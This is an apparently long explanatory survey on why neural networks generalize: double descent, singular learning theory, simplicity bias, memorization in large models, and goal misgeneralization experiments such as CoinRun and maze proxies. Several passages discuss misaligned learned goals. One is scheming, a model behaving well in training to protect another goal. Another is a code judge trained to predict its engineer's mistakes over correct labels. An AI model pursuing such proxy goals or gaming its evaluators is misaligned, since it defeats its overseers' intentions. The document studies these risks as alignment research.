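In practice, the error often falls again once a network is much larger than it needs to be to fit its training data, a pattern called double descent. The error tends to peak near the size at which a network can only just fit the data, where few solutions are available and many of them are erratic. A much larger network has many more solutions available, and the biases of its architecture and training can lead it to a better one.

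*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) provides an early example of this benefit of size. The model that generalized best in the study had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest model that could fit the data. If networks generalized only when they lacked the capacity to memorize, a model this large should have generalized poorly.

Infinitely wide networks, a mathematical limit, provide even stronger evidence. Researchers can sometimes calculate their predictions exactly using a Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues note that these models can memorize random data, yet they also make few errors on standard image datasets and show double descent. In the seven-input experiments, the infinite-width calculation closely matched the results of the much smaller trained network. Mingard and colleagues conclude that size is not an important factor in why networks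 generalize at all, though it can affect how well they generalize.

Double descent is consistent with Hubinger's 2019 claim that larger networks can be simpler, but lower test error doesn't prove that a solution has a shorter description. A larger network might instead do better by averaging out errors or finding more useful features. Double descent is also usually measured on new data that resembles the training data, where shortcuts work too.

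### The shape of the loss around a solution

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures how much each parameter can change before a solution gets noticeably worse. A solution in which only a few parameters must be set precisely takes up a larger region of the space of possible settings.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with a single parameter w and a loss of w². The settings with a loss of at most ε form an interval of length 2√ε, which is 0.02 for ε = 0.0001. If the loss were w⁴ instead, it would be flatter near zero, and the interval would be 0.2, ten times as long. In general, the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. It is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. If the loss around a solution rises quadratically in all d parameters, λ is d/2, but λ is smaller if some combinations of parameters can change without affecting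 the loss.

This volume is closely related to description length. If a solution's region fills one part in 2^k of the space, specifying that solution takes about k bits. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses this connection to explain why a network can be far more compressible than you would expect from its number of parameters.

The theory also predicts that when two solutions fit the training data equally well, an ideal Bayesian learner will favour the one with the smaller learning coefficient. If the coefficients differ by 10, the learner favours that solution by a factor of roughly n^10, where n is the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, that factor is roughly 10^30.

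*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) applied this idea to small networks that learned modular addition. The learning coefficient, estimated from the training data alone over 100 runs, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new sums improved, although training accuracy hardly changed. One would expect this if the networks were moving from a complex memorizing solution to a simpler general one.

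However, the paper's formulas don't by themselves show that the general solution is simpler. They give that solution the larger coefficient, which would make it more complex, but the formula for memorizing assumes that the network's first layer stays fixed, so the two coefficients aren't directly comparable. The final coefficient also grew with the network's width, so by this measure wider networks learned more complex solutions, even though networks of every width generalized.

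The theory also describes an ideal learner rather than gradient descent, which moves from one parameter setting to the next and may never reach the largest region. Cullen and colleagues regard the connection between the two as an open question, as does *Math for AI safety*. Pakman and colleagues see the large volume of generalizing solutions as a result of simplicity bias, not a separate explanation for it.

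### Simple for a particular network

Experiments that change the network's design provide some of the strongest criticism of simplicity bias as a general explanation. *Neural Redshift* (2024) measured the complexity of the functions computed by networks with random parameters in three ways: how rapidly the output varies, the degree of polynomial needed to describe it, and how well it compresses. Common networks favoured simple functions on all three measures.

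That partly answers John Maxwell's objection that a smooth function need not have a short description, since smoothness and short descriptions usually went together in these networks. But the bias toward simplicity depended on common components, especially ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. ReLU networks kept the bias at any depth and with parameters of any size. With other activation functions the bias could weaken, and some designs did not have it at all.

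A preference for simple functions can also be a disadvantage. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a learning procedure to design the activation function for each task. For image classification, it produced functions almost identical to the standard ones, so the usual bias toward simplicity was close to ideal. On several other tasks, the functions it produced favoured more complex solutions and performed better. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reports that changing the activation function also helped transformers learn to copy sequences, a task that is easy to describe in words.

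Simplicity therefore depends on the network. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) defines it by measuring how difficult a change is for the functions that a particular network can represent.

Modular arithmetic has a short formula, but its output jumps back to zero whenever the sum reaches a chosen number. *Neural Redshift* counts it among the complex functions that a network can learn more easily if its designers weaken the usual bias toward simple functions. That may help explain why standard networks can take so long to find the rule.

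## Whether larger models learn general rules or store more special cases

Modular division has a rule that covers every case, so a network that learns the rule needs no exceptions. Most of what a language model has to predict follows no such rule. The rule for English past tenses, for example, doesn't produce "went" or "bought", so a model has to memorize them. A larger model has room to memorize more such exceptions, which is one objection to the argument from limited capacity.

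### Why the best predictor stores rare cases

Feldman proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that when data contain many rare kinds of cases, the most accurate learner has to memorize some of its training examples. He counts an example's label as memorized if the learner gets it right after training on that example but would probably get it wrong otherwise.

Suppose a program learns to sort animals into ten classes from 50,000 photos, only one of which shows a kiwi. Nothing in the other photos shows that this round, furry-looking animal is a bird. If kiwis appear in one photo in 50,000, storing the label will correct about one error in every 50,000 new photos. If they appear in one in 5 million, it will hardly ever help. One photo isn't enough to determine which rate is correct. Storing the label does no harm in either case, so the best policy is to store all such labels,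 including those that turn out to be useless.

Each label has little effect on accuracy, but there can be many of them. Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 categories, where the i-th most common category has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 8,500 of the examples (17%) are then the only ones from their categories. Each of these that the learner gets wrong adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error on new data. Getting all 8,500 wrong would add about 8 percentage points, or 7 if the learner guesses among ten classes and is sometimes right. The best possible error rate is about 15%, so a learner that never memorized would make nearly 50% more errors than the best possible learner.

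The proof assumes that the learner can't work out the label from the rest of the data. A network that can add, for example, gains nothing from storing a sum it has seen once. Feldman's result is therefore about exceptions to the rules the learner has found, and it's compatible with the learner having found many rules. It still counts against the argument's fourth premise, since the best solution for such data is a set of rules plus a list of exceptions. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far later proofs of the same kind apply to more typical datasets.

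Feldman also shows that limiting memorization, for example by compressing a model, can reduce accuracy most on rare groups. A model too small to store the kiwi as a special case gets kiwis wrong without gaining a better rule for birds.

### Heuristics for arithmetic

Arithmetic can be done with a complete rule, so it can be used to test whether language models learn one. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

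The researchers identified the circuit that does arithmetic using a method called activation patching. While a model worked on one problem, they replaced the output of a single component with its output on a different problem, then measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama3-8B, the circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance when they fixed all other components at their average output.

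The second half of the network's layers produces the answer, and about 200 neurons per layer were enough to do this for each operation. The researchers could match 91% of these 3,200 neurons to simple patterns. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range more likely. Others respond when a number in the problem is even or falls within a certain range. No single neuron determines the answer, but several together can. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 and one for answers ending in 8 would leave only 158, 168 and 178 as candidates.

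When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems with that pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or a memorized table.

This is close to the well-compressed kludge described earlier. There are about half a million sums with answers up to 1,000, so each of the 3,200 neurons must help with many of them. Limited capacity could explain why a model doesn't store every sum separately, but it didn't lead these models to the rule for addition. The researchers report similar results for Llama3-70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama3-8B, so greater size didn't lead to the rule either.

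The 96% describes the whole circuit, not how much of the model's behaviour the named heuristics explain. The researchers also chose the patterns by looking at the neurons. The models read a number such as 226 as a single token, which hides the digits used in schoolbook addition. A model that reads digits separately might therefore learn something closer to an algorithm. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that heuristics and exact calculation can coexist in one model. How language models do arithmetic remains an open question, according to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026).

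Small networks trained only on arithmetic can learn a real algorithm. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out in full how small transformers do modular addition. The networks turn numbers into rotations of a circle. To add 100 and 50 modulo 113, for example, a network can combine 100/113 of a turn with 50/113 of a turn. The total is one full turn plus 37/113, so the answer is 37. The networks use several of these circles at once, each turning at a different speed. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by removing parts of the calculation and checking the effect. They found that grokking is less sudden than it looks, because the rotation circuit builds up gradually before the network removes its memorized answers.

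Even for this task, networks don't necessarily learn the algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings produced different circuits.

The much larger language models thus use the less general method, but their size is probably not the reason. The small networks were trained on one operation over and over, while sums are rare in a language model's training text. A heuristic that narrows down the answer also improves a language model's predictions immediately.

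### A model of orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict extremely well without learning the law behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones, and its predictions for new solar systems explained over 99.99% of the variation. The simulations all followed Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

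To test whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers trained it further on 100 small datasets made from simple functions of masses, positions and velocities, then looked at how it extrapolated. A model that represents these quantities should readily learn such functions, but this one often gave different predictions for very similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

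They then trained the model to predict the force of gravity and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one formula, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly gave the correct law every time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of one universal law.

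Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of Vafa and colleagues' model, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by a separate token. The network therefore began training with no information about which bins were next to each other. It never learned an accurate map of space, so it couldn't calculate distances reliably.

Liu and colleagues gave a transformer exact coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. When the transformer was given 100 earlier positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly from its internal activity, but the force only roughly. When it was given only the last two positions, the reverse was true. The transformer seems to have fitted an ellipse to the planet's path in the first case, as Kepler did,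 and calculated forces in the second, as Newton did. This evidence is indirect, because a network doesn't necessarily use everything researchers can read from it.

The ellipse is also a general rule. It fits every orbit in the data and gave more accurate long-range predictions than the forces did. A model's failure to learn Newton's law is therefore weak evidence that it stores special cases. The five formulas are stronger evidence, but they describe the original model after further training on a new task. They may show how a network handles that task without having learned to represent force, rather than how it predicts orbits.

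Making the network larger didn't solve the problem. In a simplified version of the task, using more than about eight values to represent each position hardly improved the map of space. The transformer found Newton's forces only when the researchers restricted its input, which didn't limit its storage.

### Newer models in unfamiliar positions

Evidence about the leading commercial models is harder to interpret because their training data are secret. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, dealt with this by comparing positions that must have appeared often in the training data with positions that almost certainly hadn't. They used 500 positions that are common in master games, 500 that arose after ten random moves by each side, and 500 with pieces placed at random. The same rules determine which moves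 are legal in all three sets.

| Model | Illegal moves in common positions | After random moves | With randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

A player who knows how the pieces move shouldn't break the rules so much more often on an odd-looking board. Progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was also uneven. The average loss of advantage per move, as judged by a chess program, fell by 70% in common positions but by only 6% with randomly placed pieces.

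However, all of these results come from models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average error with randomly placed pieces fell by 65%. Some of Claude's "illegal" moves were only badly formatted answers. Stronger models have since replaced all the models tested. The results show that capable models could still rely heavily on familiar patterns in early 2026, but they don't show whether larger models do so more, because successive models differ in their data and training methods as well as their size.

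### Skills in order of use

One theory of scaling predicts that larger models gain general rules and special cases together. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that predicting text takes a vast number of separate skills, which they call quanta. A skill might be recalling a single fact or continuing any numbered sequence. Models should learn the most frequently useful skills first, because those reduce the loss most. If each skill takes C parameters, a model with N parameters will learn the N/C most useful ones.

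Suppose that the k-th most useful skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to

k^−(α+1),

and that lacking a skill costs the same amount whenever the model needs it. Adding up the shares of all the skills a model lacks gives a loss proportional to n^−α, where n is the number of skills it has learned. The loss therefore falls as a power of model size, as it does in practice.

For the Pythia language models, Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083. A model ten times larger would have ten times as many skills, and its rarest skill would be useful about one-twelfth as often as the smaller model's rarest. The nine tenths of its skills that the smaller model lacks would together reduce the remaining loss by only 17%. The theory doesn't distinguish between rules and exceptions, so a larger model would gain both rarely useful rules and rarely needed facts.

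The researchers tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Wider networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. For each subtask, networks below a fairly definite size failed, although the average loss fell smoothly as width increased.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 of a small model's predictions by how similarly they would change the model's parameters in training, and treated each group as a skill. The group sizes fell off as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, while the theory predicts 1.08. Most predictions also improved gradually over several model sizes, so if discrete skills exist, most predictions must depend on several of them.

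*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly longer training reduces the loss. According to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), repeating the same text doesn't provide new rare skills, so a larger model can run out of things to learn.

In Michaud and colleagues' theory, a larger model has every skill of a smaller one plus some more, so it can never replace fifty exceptions with a single rule. They acknowledge that scaling might instead change what networks learn altogether, which would matter a great deal for the capacity argument.

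Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with artificial tasks. One task was to learn an arbitrary ordering of 100 tokens, and another was modular addition. Each task had 10,000 problems, half of them kept for testing. Only the larger models learned the tasks when these were rare in the training data, and those models also did well on the test problems, which they could not have memorized.

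The researchers attribute this to forgetting. In a small model, training on ordinary text overwrites what the model has just learned from a few examples of a rare task. A larger model retains more of it until the next examples arrive. Huang and colleagues suggest that memorization can therefore help a model learn a rule, by preserving examples until there are enough of them. Stored cases seem to be a step towards the rule here, rather than an alternative to it as in the capacity argument.

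### Three claims about size

The objection that large models store special cases could mean that they can memorize more, that they do memorize more, or that they generalize less.

Larger models can almost certainly memorize more, since both Morris et al. and Nguyen et al. found that capacity grows with the number of parameters.

Larger models usually memorize more when their training data are the same. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, prompted 20 models from six families with 32 tokens from their training data and checked whether they reproduced the next 32 exactly. The success rate rose steadily with size within families, and larger models reproduced rarer text. But rates differed by up to a factor of 100 between families, largely because of their training data, and reached nearly 10% in one family trained only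 on code. *TRAP* (2026) found that when training settings were the same, size mostly affected how fast models memorized.

The claim that larger models generalize less has much less support. Larger models learned the rarer rules in Huang and colleagues' experiments, and *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026) found that, in both model families it examined, the larger of two models scored higher on reasoning tests. Memorizing and generalizing can also increase together. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) found that larger image generators began to memorize sooner, but their best fit to new data was also better than that of smaller ones.

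The wider transformers that kept to their stored regression tasks are one exception. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) found another in *Latent Taxonomies*. They invented eight creatures, grouped them by shared properties, and mixed sentences about them into the training text of existing language models. One creature had a property that the text never mentioned for its closest relative, and models tended to extend the property to that relative. This tendency was weaker in larger models, which also memorized the stated facts faster.

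Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the larger models grouped the creatures less because they memorized the facts quickly. The capacity argument predicts this pattern, but storage probably has little to do with it, since a few dozen facts take up almost no room even in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters. The models also couldn't have determined whether the relative shared the property, so not extending it wasn't a mistake. The unseen problems in Huang and colleagues' study, by contrast, had right answers.

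The evidence supports the first claim. It also supports the second for models trained on the same data, but it doesn't support the third as a general rule. All of it concerns skills and facts, and none of the experiments measured how many goals a model has. Feldman's reasoning would apply to goals only if a rare situation rewarded something that the model's general goal didn't already lead it to do.

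## Why the simplest goal may not be the intended one

Even if limited capacity, or a bias toward simple solutions, leaves a network with one general goal, it could be the wrong goal. In mazes where every door is red, "go to red things" is as general as "go to doors" and earns the same reward. Hubinger and colleagues argue that in most cases some unintended goal will also be simpler than the intended one.

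### Many goals fit the same training

Training selects a model for its behaviour, so it can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same actions. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward whenever a lamp is on. The only way to turn on the lamp is to press a button, which lights it ten seconds later. An agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamp light would both press the button as often as they could. The timing of the reward shows that it comes from the lamp, but this doesn't help if both agents act the same way. Training may therefore not select the intended goal even when the data contain enough information to identify it.

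Many goals other than the intended one may produce the same behaviour in training. Whether any of them has a shorter description depends on how long the intended goal's description is and how many alternatives the training data rule out. Suppose the intended goal takes 40 bits to describe, which leaves about a trillion shorter descriptions. If one in a billion of those would earn full reward in training, about 1,000 shorter goals fit the data. If more varied training cuts that share to one in 100 trillion, probably none do. But if the intended goal takes 60 bits, the same share would still leave more than 10,000 shorter alternatives.

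To make the intended goal the easiest one to learn, developers would need to find at least one situation where each rival goal with a shorter description recommends the wrong action. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that this gets "exponentially harder" as the intended goal gets more complex, because each extra bit in its description doubles the number of shorter descriptions.

The number of situations needed may grow much more slowly, however, because one situation can rule out many rivals at once. If each new situation eliminated half of the remaining rivals, 40 situations would be enough to eliminate a trillion. The rivals that are hardest to eliminate are those that agree with the intended goal in nearly every situation the developers can produce. For example, a thousand more mazes with red doors would not eliminate "go to red things".

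### Proxies that save computation

A proxy goal can also be easier to pursue. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the example of a cleaning robot whose goal is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest source of dust is the floor, so the robot cleans well. Later it might find that it can collect more by vacuuming the soil out of a potted plant.

Hubinger and colleagues describe proxies as a form of pre-computation. An agent with the intended goal has to work out, each time it acts, which intermediate results will lead to reward. If training gives the agent a good proxy instead, it can use that computation to make better plans. An agent with even an imperfect proxy may then earn more reward than one with the intended goal, as long as the proxy's relationship to the reward is fairly stable. Langosco and colleagues cite a 2010 paper that similarly concludes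 that agents with limited experience or computation often earn more of the true reward if their designers train them on a proxy.

Complex environments should strengthen this effect, because they make the intended goal harder to work out and offer more proxies. A penalty on running time makes learned optimizers less likely, but if one develops anyway, the penalty may favour a proxy that takes less computation than the intended goal.

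The order in which a network learns may favour proxies too. An agent trained to clean a room can benefit from aiming for dust once it can predict how its movements affect dust. To benefit from aiming for a clean room, it must also understand how collecting dust affects the room. Gradient descent tends to build parts that are useful immediately, so Hubinger and colleagues expect agents to learn to pursue proxies well first and to acquire the intended goal later, if at all.

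### Evolution and the narrow channel of DNA

Their main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favours organisms that spread their genes, but few people care how common their genes are. People care about things like food, company, sex and avoiding pain, which helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. They may pursue these even when doing so no longer spreads their genes, and some decide not to have children.

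These proxies save a great deal of computation. Because stubbing a toe hurts, a child has a reason to avoid it without working out that the injury might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later, as it would have to if it cared only about spreading its genes.

The proxies also have shorter descriptions. Evolution can shape a brain only through DNA, and early humans could not learn from their senses that DNA existed. To give them the goal of spreading it, the genome would have had to encode a model of genes and what affects their spread. Food and pain are much easier to specify because they relate directly to what the senses detect.

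Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an analogy and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. One difference is that nothing in training limits information as tightly as DNA does. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, so it has to specify the whole body in at most about 6 billion bits. A model with 8 billion parameters can hold nearly five times as much.

A more important difference is the information available to the learner. Early humans had no evidence about DNA, while a language model is trained on a vast amount of text about what people want. If it already has the concepts that the intended goal depends on, that goal may take only a few more bits to specify. But learning about a goal doesn't necessarily mean adopting it. People have since discovered DNA, and most have not made spreading it their aim. Some simplicity arguments about scheming, in which a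 model behaves well in training to protect a different goal, rely on the same distinction.

The example of evolution also fits poorly with the idea that compression produces a single general goal. DNA can carry only a limited amount of information, yet humans ended up with many separate proxies. Evolution is therefore better evidence that simple proxies can displace the intended goal than that limited capacity produces one goal.

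### Goals too complex to represent

Too little capacity can distort a goal even if training rules out every rival goal. Hubinger and colleagues call a model approximately aligned if its goal differs from the intended one only because it can't represent that goal exactly. For example, a network trained to go to doors, but with room for only a crude concept of a door, might go to any tall rectangle. That would work in most buildings, but the network might sometimes go to a wardrobe instead.

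They describe large capacity as "both a blessing and a curse" because it reduces this kind of error but makes a learned optimizer more likely. They also say it is unclear how capacity affects other kinds of misalignment, such as deception. A large model could easily fit thousands of short goals, so approximation is probably a serious problem only when the intended goal depends on concepts that the model can barely represent. In that case, stronger pressure to compress would make the goal less accurate.

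### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Image classifiers can learn a simple rule instead of the intended one. Experiments showed this before anyone tested it on the goals of agents. For example, a network that Geirhos and colleagues trained to tell stars from moons used only their position. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured how strong the preference for simple rules can be.

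In one experiment, researchers joined pictures of handwritten digits to photos of vehicles, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. A network could classify the combined pictures using either half, but all four of the large networks they tested used only the digit. Swapping the vehicle didn't change the networks' answers, while swapping the digit lowered their accuracy to chance. One of the networks classified 95.4% of the vehicles correctly when trained on vehicles alone, so lack of capacity can't explain why it ignored them in the combined pictures.

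The researchers also created artificial data in which they could define a feature's simplicity exactly, as the smallest number of straight pieces needed for a boundary that separates the two classes. When the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the class perfectly, a network used only the simple feature.

In another test, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple one and scored about 95% on new data. They scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training data, so they had presumably memorized many of the exceptions. Under the argument's fourth premise, training should avoid this combination of a simple rule and a list of exceptions.

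Combining several networks didn't solve the problem, nor did training on examples altered to fool them. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the digit-and-vehicle pictures and reports that networks generally do learn about the vehicles, assuming that the top-ranked components of what a network has learned are its most important features. A network may therefore learn more about the complex feature than its answers show.

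### When more data removes a shortcut

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict when a network will abandon a shortcut. They add the number of bits needed to describe a rule to the number needed to correct its predictions. For N training examples, the total is

L + N × D,

where L is the length of the rule and D is the average number of extra bits per example compared with perfect knowledge of the probabilities. A learner that compresses as well as possible picks the rule with the lowest total.

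One experiment tested this on coloured digits, which a network had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The intended rule used the digit's shape, while colour was a simpler but less reliable clue. In a second version, the pictures had watermarks that predicted the label well, but a network could use them only by memorizing many patterns. The table uses invented numbers to show how the totals might compare.

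| Rule | Length (L) | Extra bits per example (D) | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 10,000 | Total for 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.15 | 250 | 1,600 | 30,100 |
| Digit shape | 600 | 0.05 | 650 | 1,100 | 10,600 |
| Watermarks as well | 5,600 | 0 | 5,600 | 5,600 | 5,600 |

Colour is the best choice below 5,000 examples, digit shape between 5,000 and 100,000, and watermarks above that. So more data can first push a network toward the intended rule, digit shape, and then away from it if other clues predict the training labels even better. When the risk is that the network will learn to use watermarks instead, a preference for short descriptions protects the intended rule.

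Across Marty and colleagues' experiments, the predicted switching points correlated at 0.976 with those of real networks, although the networks changed more gradually than the theory implies. They estimated a rule's length from how quickly a network learned it, so "simple" here means easy for that network to learn. They also suggest that pretraining makes complex rules easier to learn, because the network has already learned some of what it needs.

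More varied sources of data can make a shortcut less accurate, so that the network switches to the intended rule sooner. If relying on colour took 0.55 bits per example instead of 0.15, the network would switch to digit shape after 1,000 examples instead of 5,000. But if the shortcut is exactly as accurate as the intended rule throughout training, both rules need the same number of bits to encode the data, and the network uses the shorter rule however many examples there are.

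### Moving the coin in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues created this situation in CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward of 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers placed the coin at random in new levels, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

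The researchers also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares helped more. As a baseline, they estimated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin by accident. Even the agents trained with every coin at the end reached it somewhat more often than this, so the coin may have had a slight influence on them.

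A further test casts doubt on the idea that the agent had a single goal. The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was next to the end wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Training had produced two different proxies in one agent, since the actor's behaviour fitted the goal "move right" while the critic's estimates fitted "be at the wall".

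Another experiment used mazes with keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that key collecting was easier to learn because the agent had chances to collect keys more often than it earned reward.

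### Searching for levels with high regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues investigated what share of training levels must distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. They built three kinds of maze on 13-by-13 grids and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. They first used domain randomization, a standard method that draws levels from a fixed distribution and trains the agent to earn a high average reward.

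| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese placed at random | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

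Average reward is a weak signal of which goal an agent has learned when the intended goal and the proxy rarely call for different behavior. Suppose each level offers a reward of at most 1, and the two goals differ in one level in 1,000. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly falls at most 0.001 short of the best possible average reward. If training stops once the agent is within 0.001 of that average, it may produce an agent that pursues the proxy.

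The researchers therefore tested methods based on regret, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. In a distinguishing level, an agent that pursues the proxy can have a regret of 1, however rare such levels are. These methods use an adversary, a program that searches for levels where the agent's regret is high and adds them to the agent's training. The ideal version minimizes the agent's worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent within a small margin of this ideal is also within that margin of the best possible reward in any mix of the available levels.

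The experiments compared two adversaries. Prioritized level replay stores levels with high regret and reuses them. ACCEL also edits the stored levels to create similar ones. In the corner environment, both methods produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while domain randomization failed at that share. With exact regret values, ACCEL worked well in all three environments even when one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

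Calculating exact regret requires a program that finds the best solution to every maze, and developers won't have an equivalent for most real tasks. The researchers also tried estimating the best possible reward from the highest reward an agent had earned so far in each level. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization on keys and chests. High scores were hard to achieve by chance in levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated the regret there.

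Choosing levels only because the agent does badly in them doesn't work either. In the corner environment, when the adversary selected levels for low reward instead of high regret, usually about 80% of the levels it stored were mazes where the agent couldn't reach the cheese at all. The agents didn't learn to do well even in ordinary levels.

Longer training helped only slightly. On the dish mazes, domain randomization overcame the proxy when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, but this took more than the usual 200 million steps. With a smaller share of these levels, it still did much worse than most of the regret-based methods after 1.5 billion steps.

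The dish mazes also show that the way a network receives information can affect its goal. Six of the input grids showed the position of the dish, and only one showed the position of the cheese. When the researchers used one grid for each, all the methods were fairly resistant to the proxy, even with few distinguishing levels. Extra grids for the dish made domain randomization much more likely to produce an agent that pursued it. These grids made the dish easier for the network to detect, although "go to the dish" was no shorter in English.

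### Goals that training cannot distinguish

Regret-based methods work only if the adversary can find or create levels that distinguish between the possible goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when no such levels are available. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every distribution of situations available for training.

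Suppose the training method could produce any agent that performs optimally in training, and that the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and another goal that would lead to much worse results if pursued elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may then produce an agent that pursues the other goal. The proof is short because the method could produce such an agent by assumption.

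Their example is a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If the training programs are simple enough, the engineer is always right, so "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" lead to identical answers. The two goals produce different answers only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, so adding a million more programs that the engineer can judge correctly wouldn't distinguish them.

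If the engineer makes mistakes that the model can learn to predict, the two goals lead to different labels in training, but the feedback rewards the unintended one. Friedl and colleagues prove that in this case, every agent that performs optimally in training will predict the engineer's labels, even when it could give more accurate ones.

When all the labels are correct, the theorem shows that the wrong goal is possible, but not that it is likely. It assumes that training does not favour any agent over others that perform equally well, whereas simplicity bias favours the simpler ones. Either goal could be the simpler one. The intended goal would be simpler if predicting the engineer required a detailed model of what a particular person knows and overlooks. But if the engineer relies on a few superficial checks, copying those could be far simpler than understanding the code.

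### Variety that separates goals

The CoinRun levels were diverse enough that the agent couldn't succeed by memorizing a few routes. Langosco and colleagues observe that this variety didn't prevent goal misgeneralization and that "diversity of a different sort is needed". Varying the obstacles taught the agent to run and jump in unfamiliar levels, but the coin was still at the end of every training level.

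Even levels that distinguish the goals may not distinguish them enough. In another of their experiments, the cheese was placed somewhere in a region around the corner of a maze instead of always in the corner. Heading for the corner was no longer a perfect strategy, but agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found something similar when they restricted the cheese in their distinguishing levels to an area near the corner. Whatever the size of the area, agents trained with domain randomization did badly in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The regret-based methods succeeded in some cases.

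Developers may not know in advance which proxies they need to rule out. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore examines whether developers can predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from its training. The study compares more than 100 training procedures and tests each resulting agent in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

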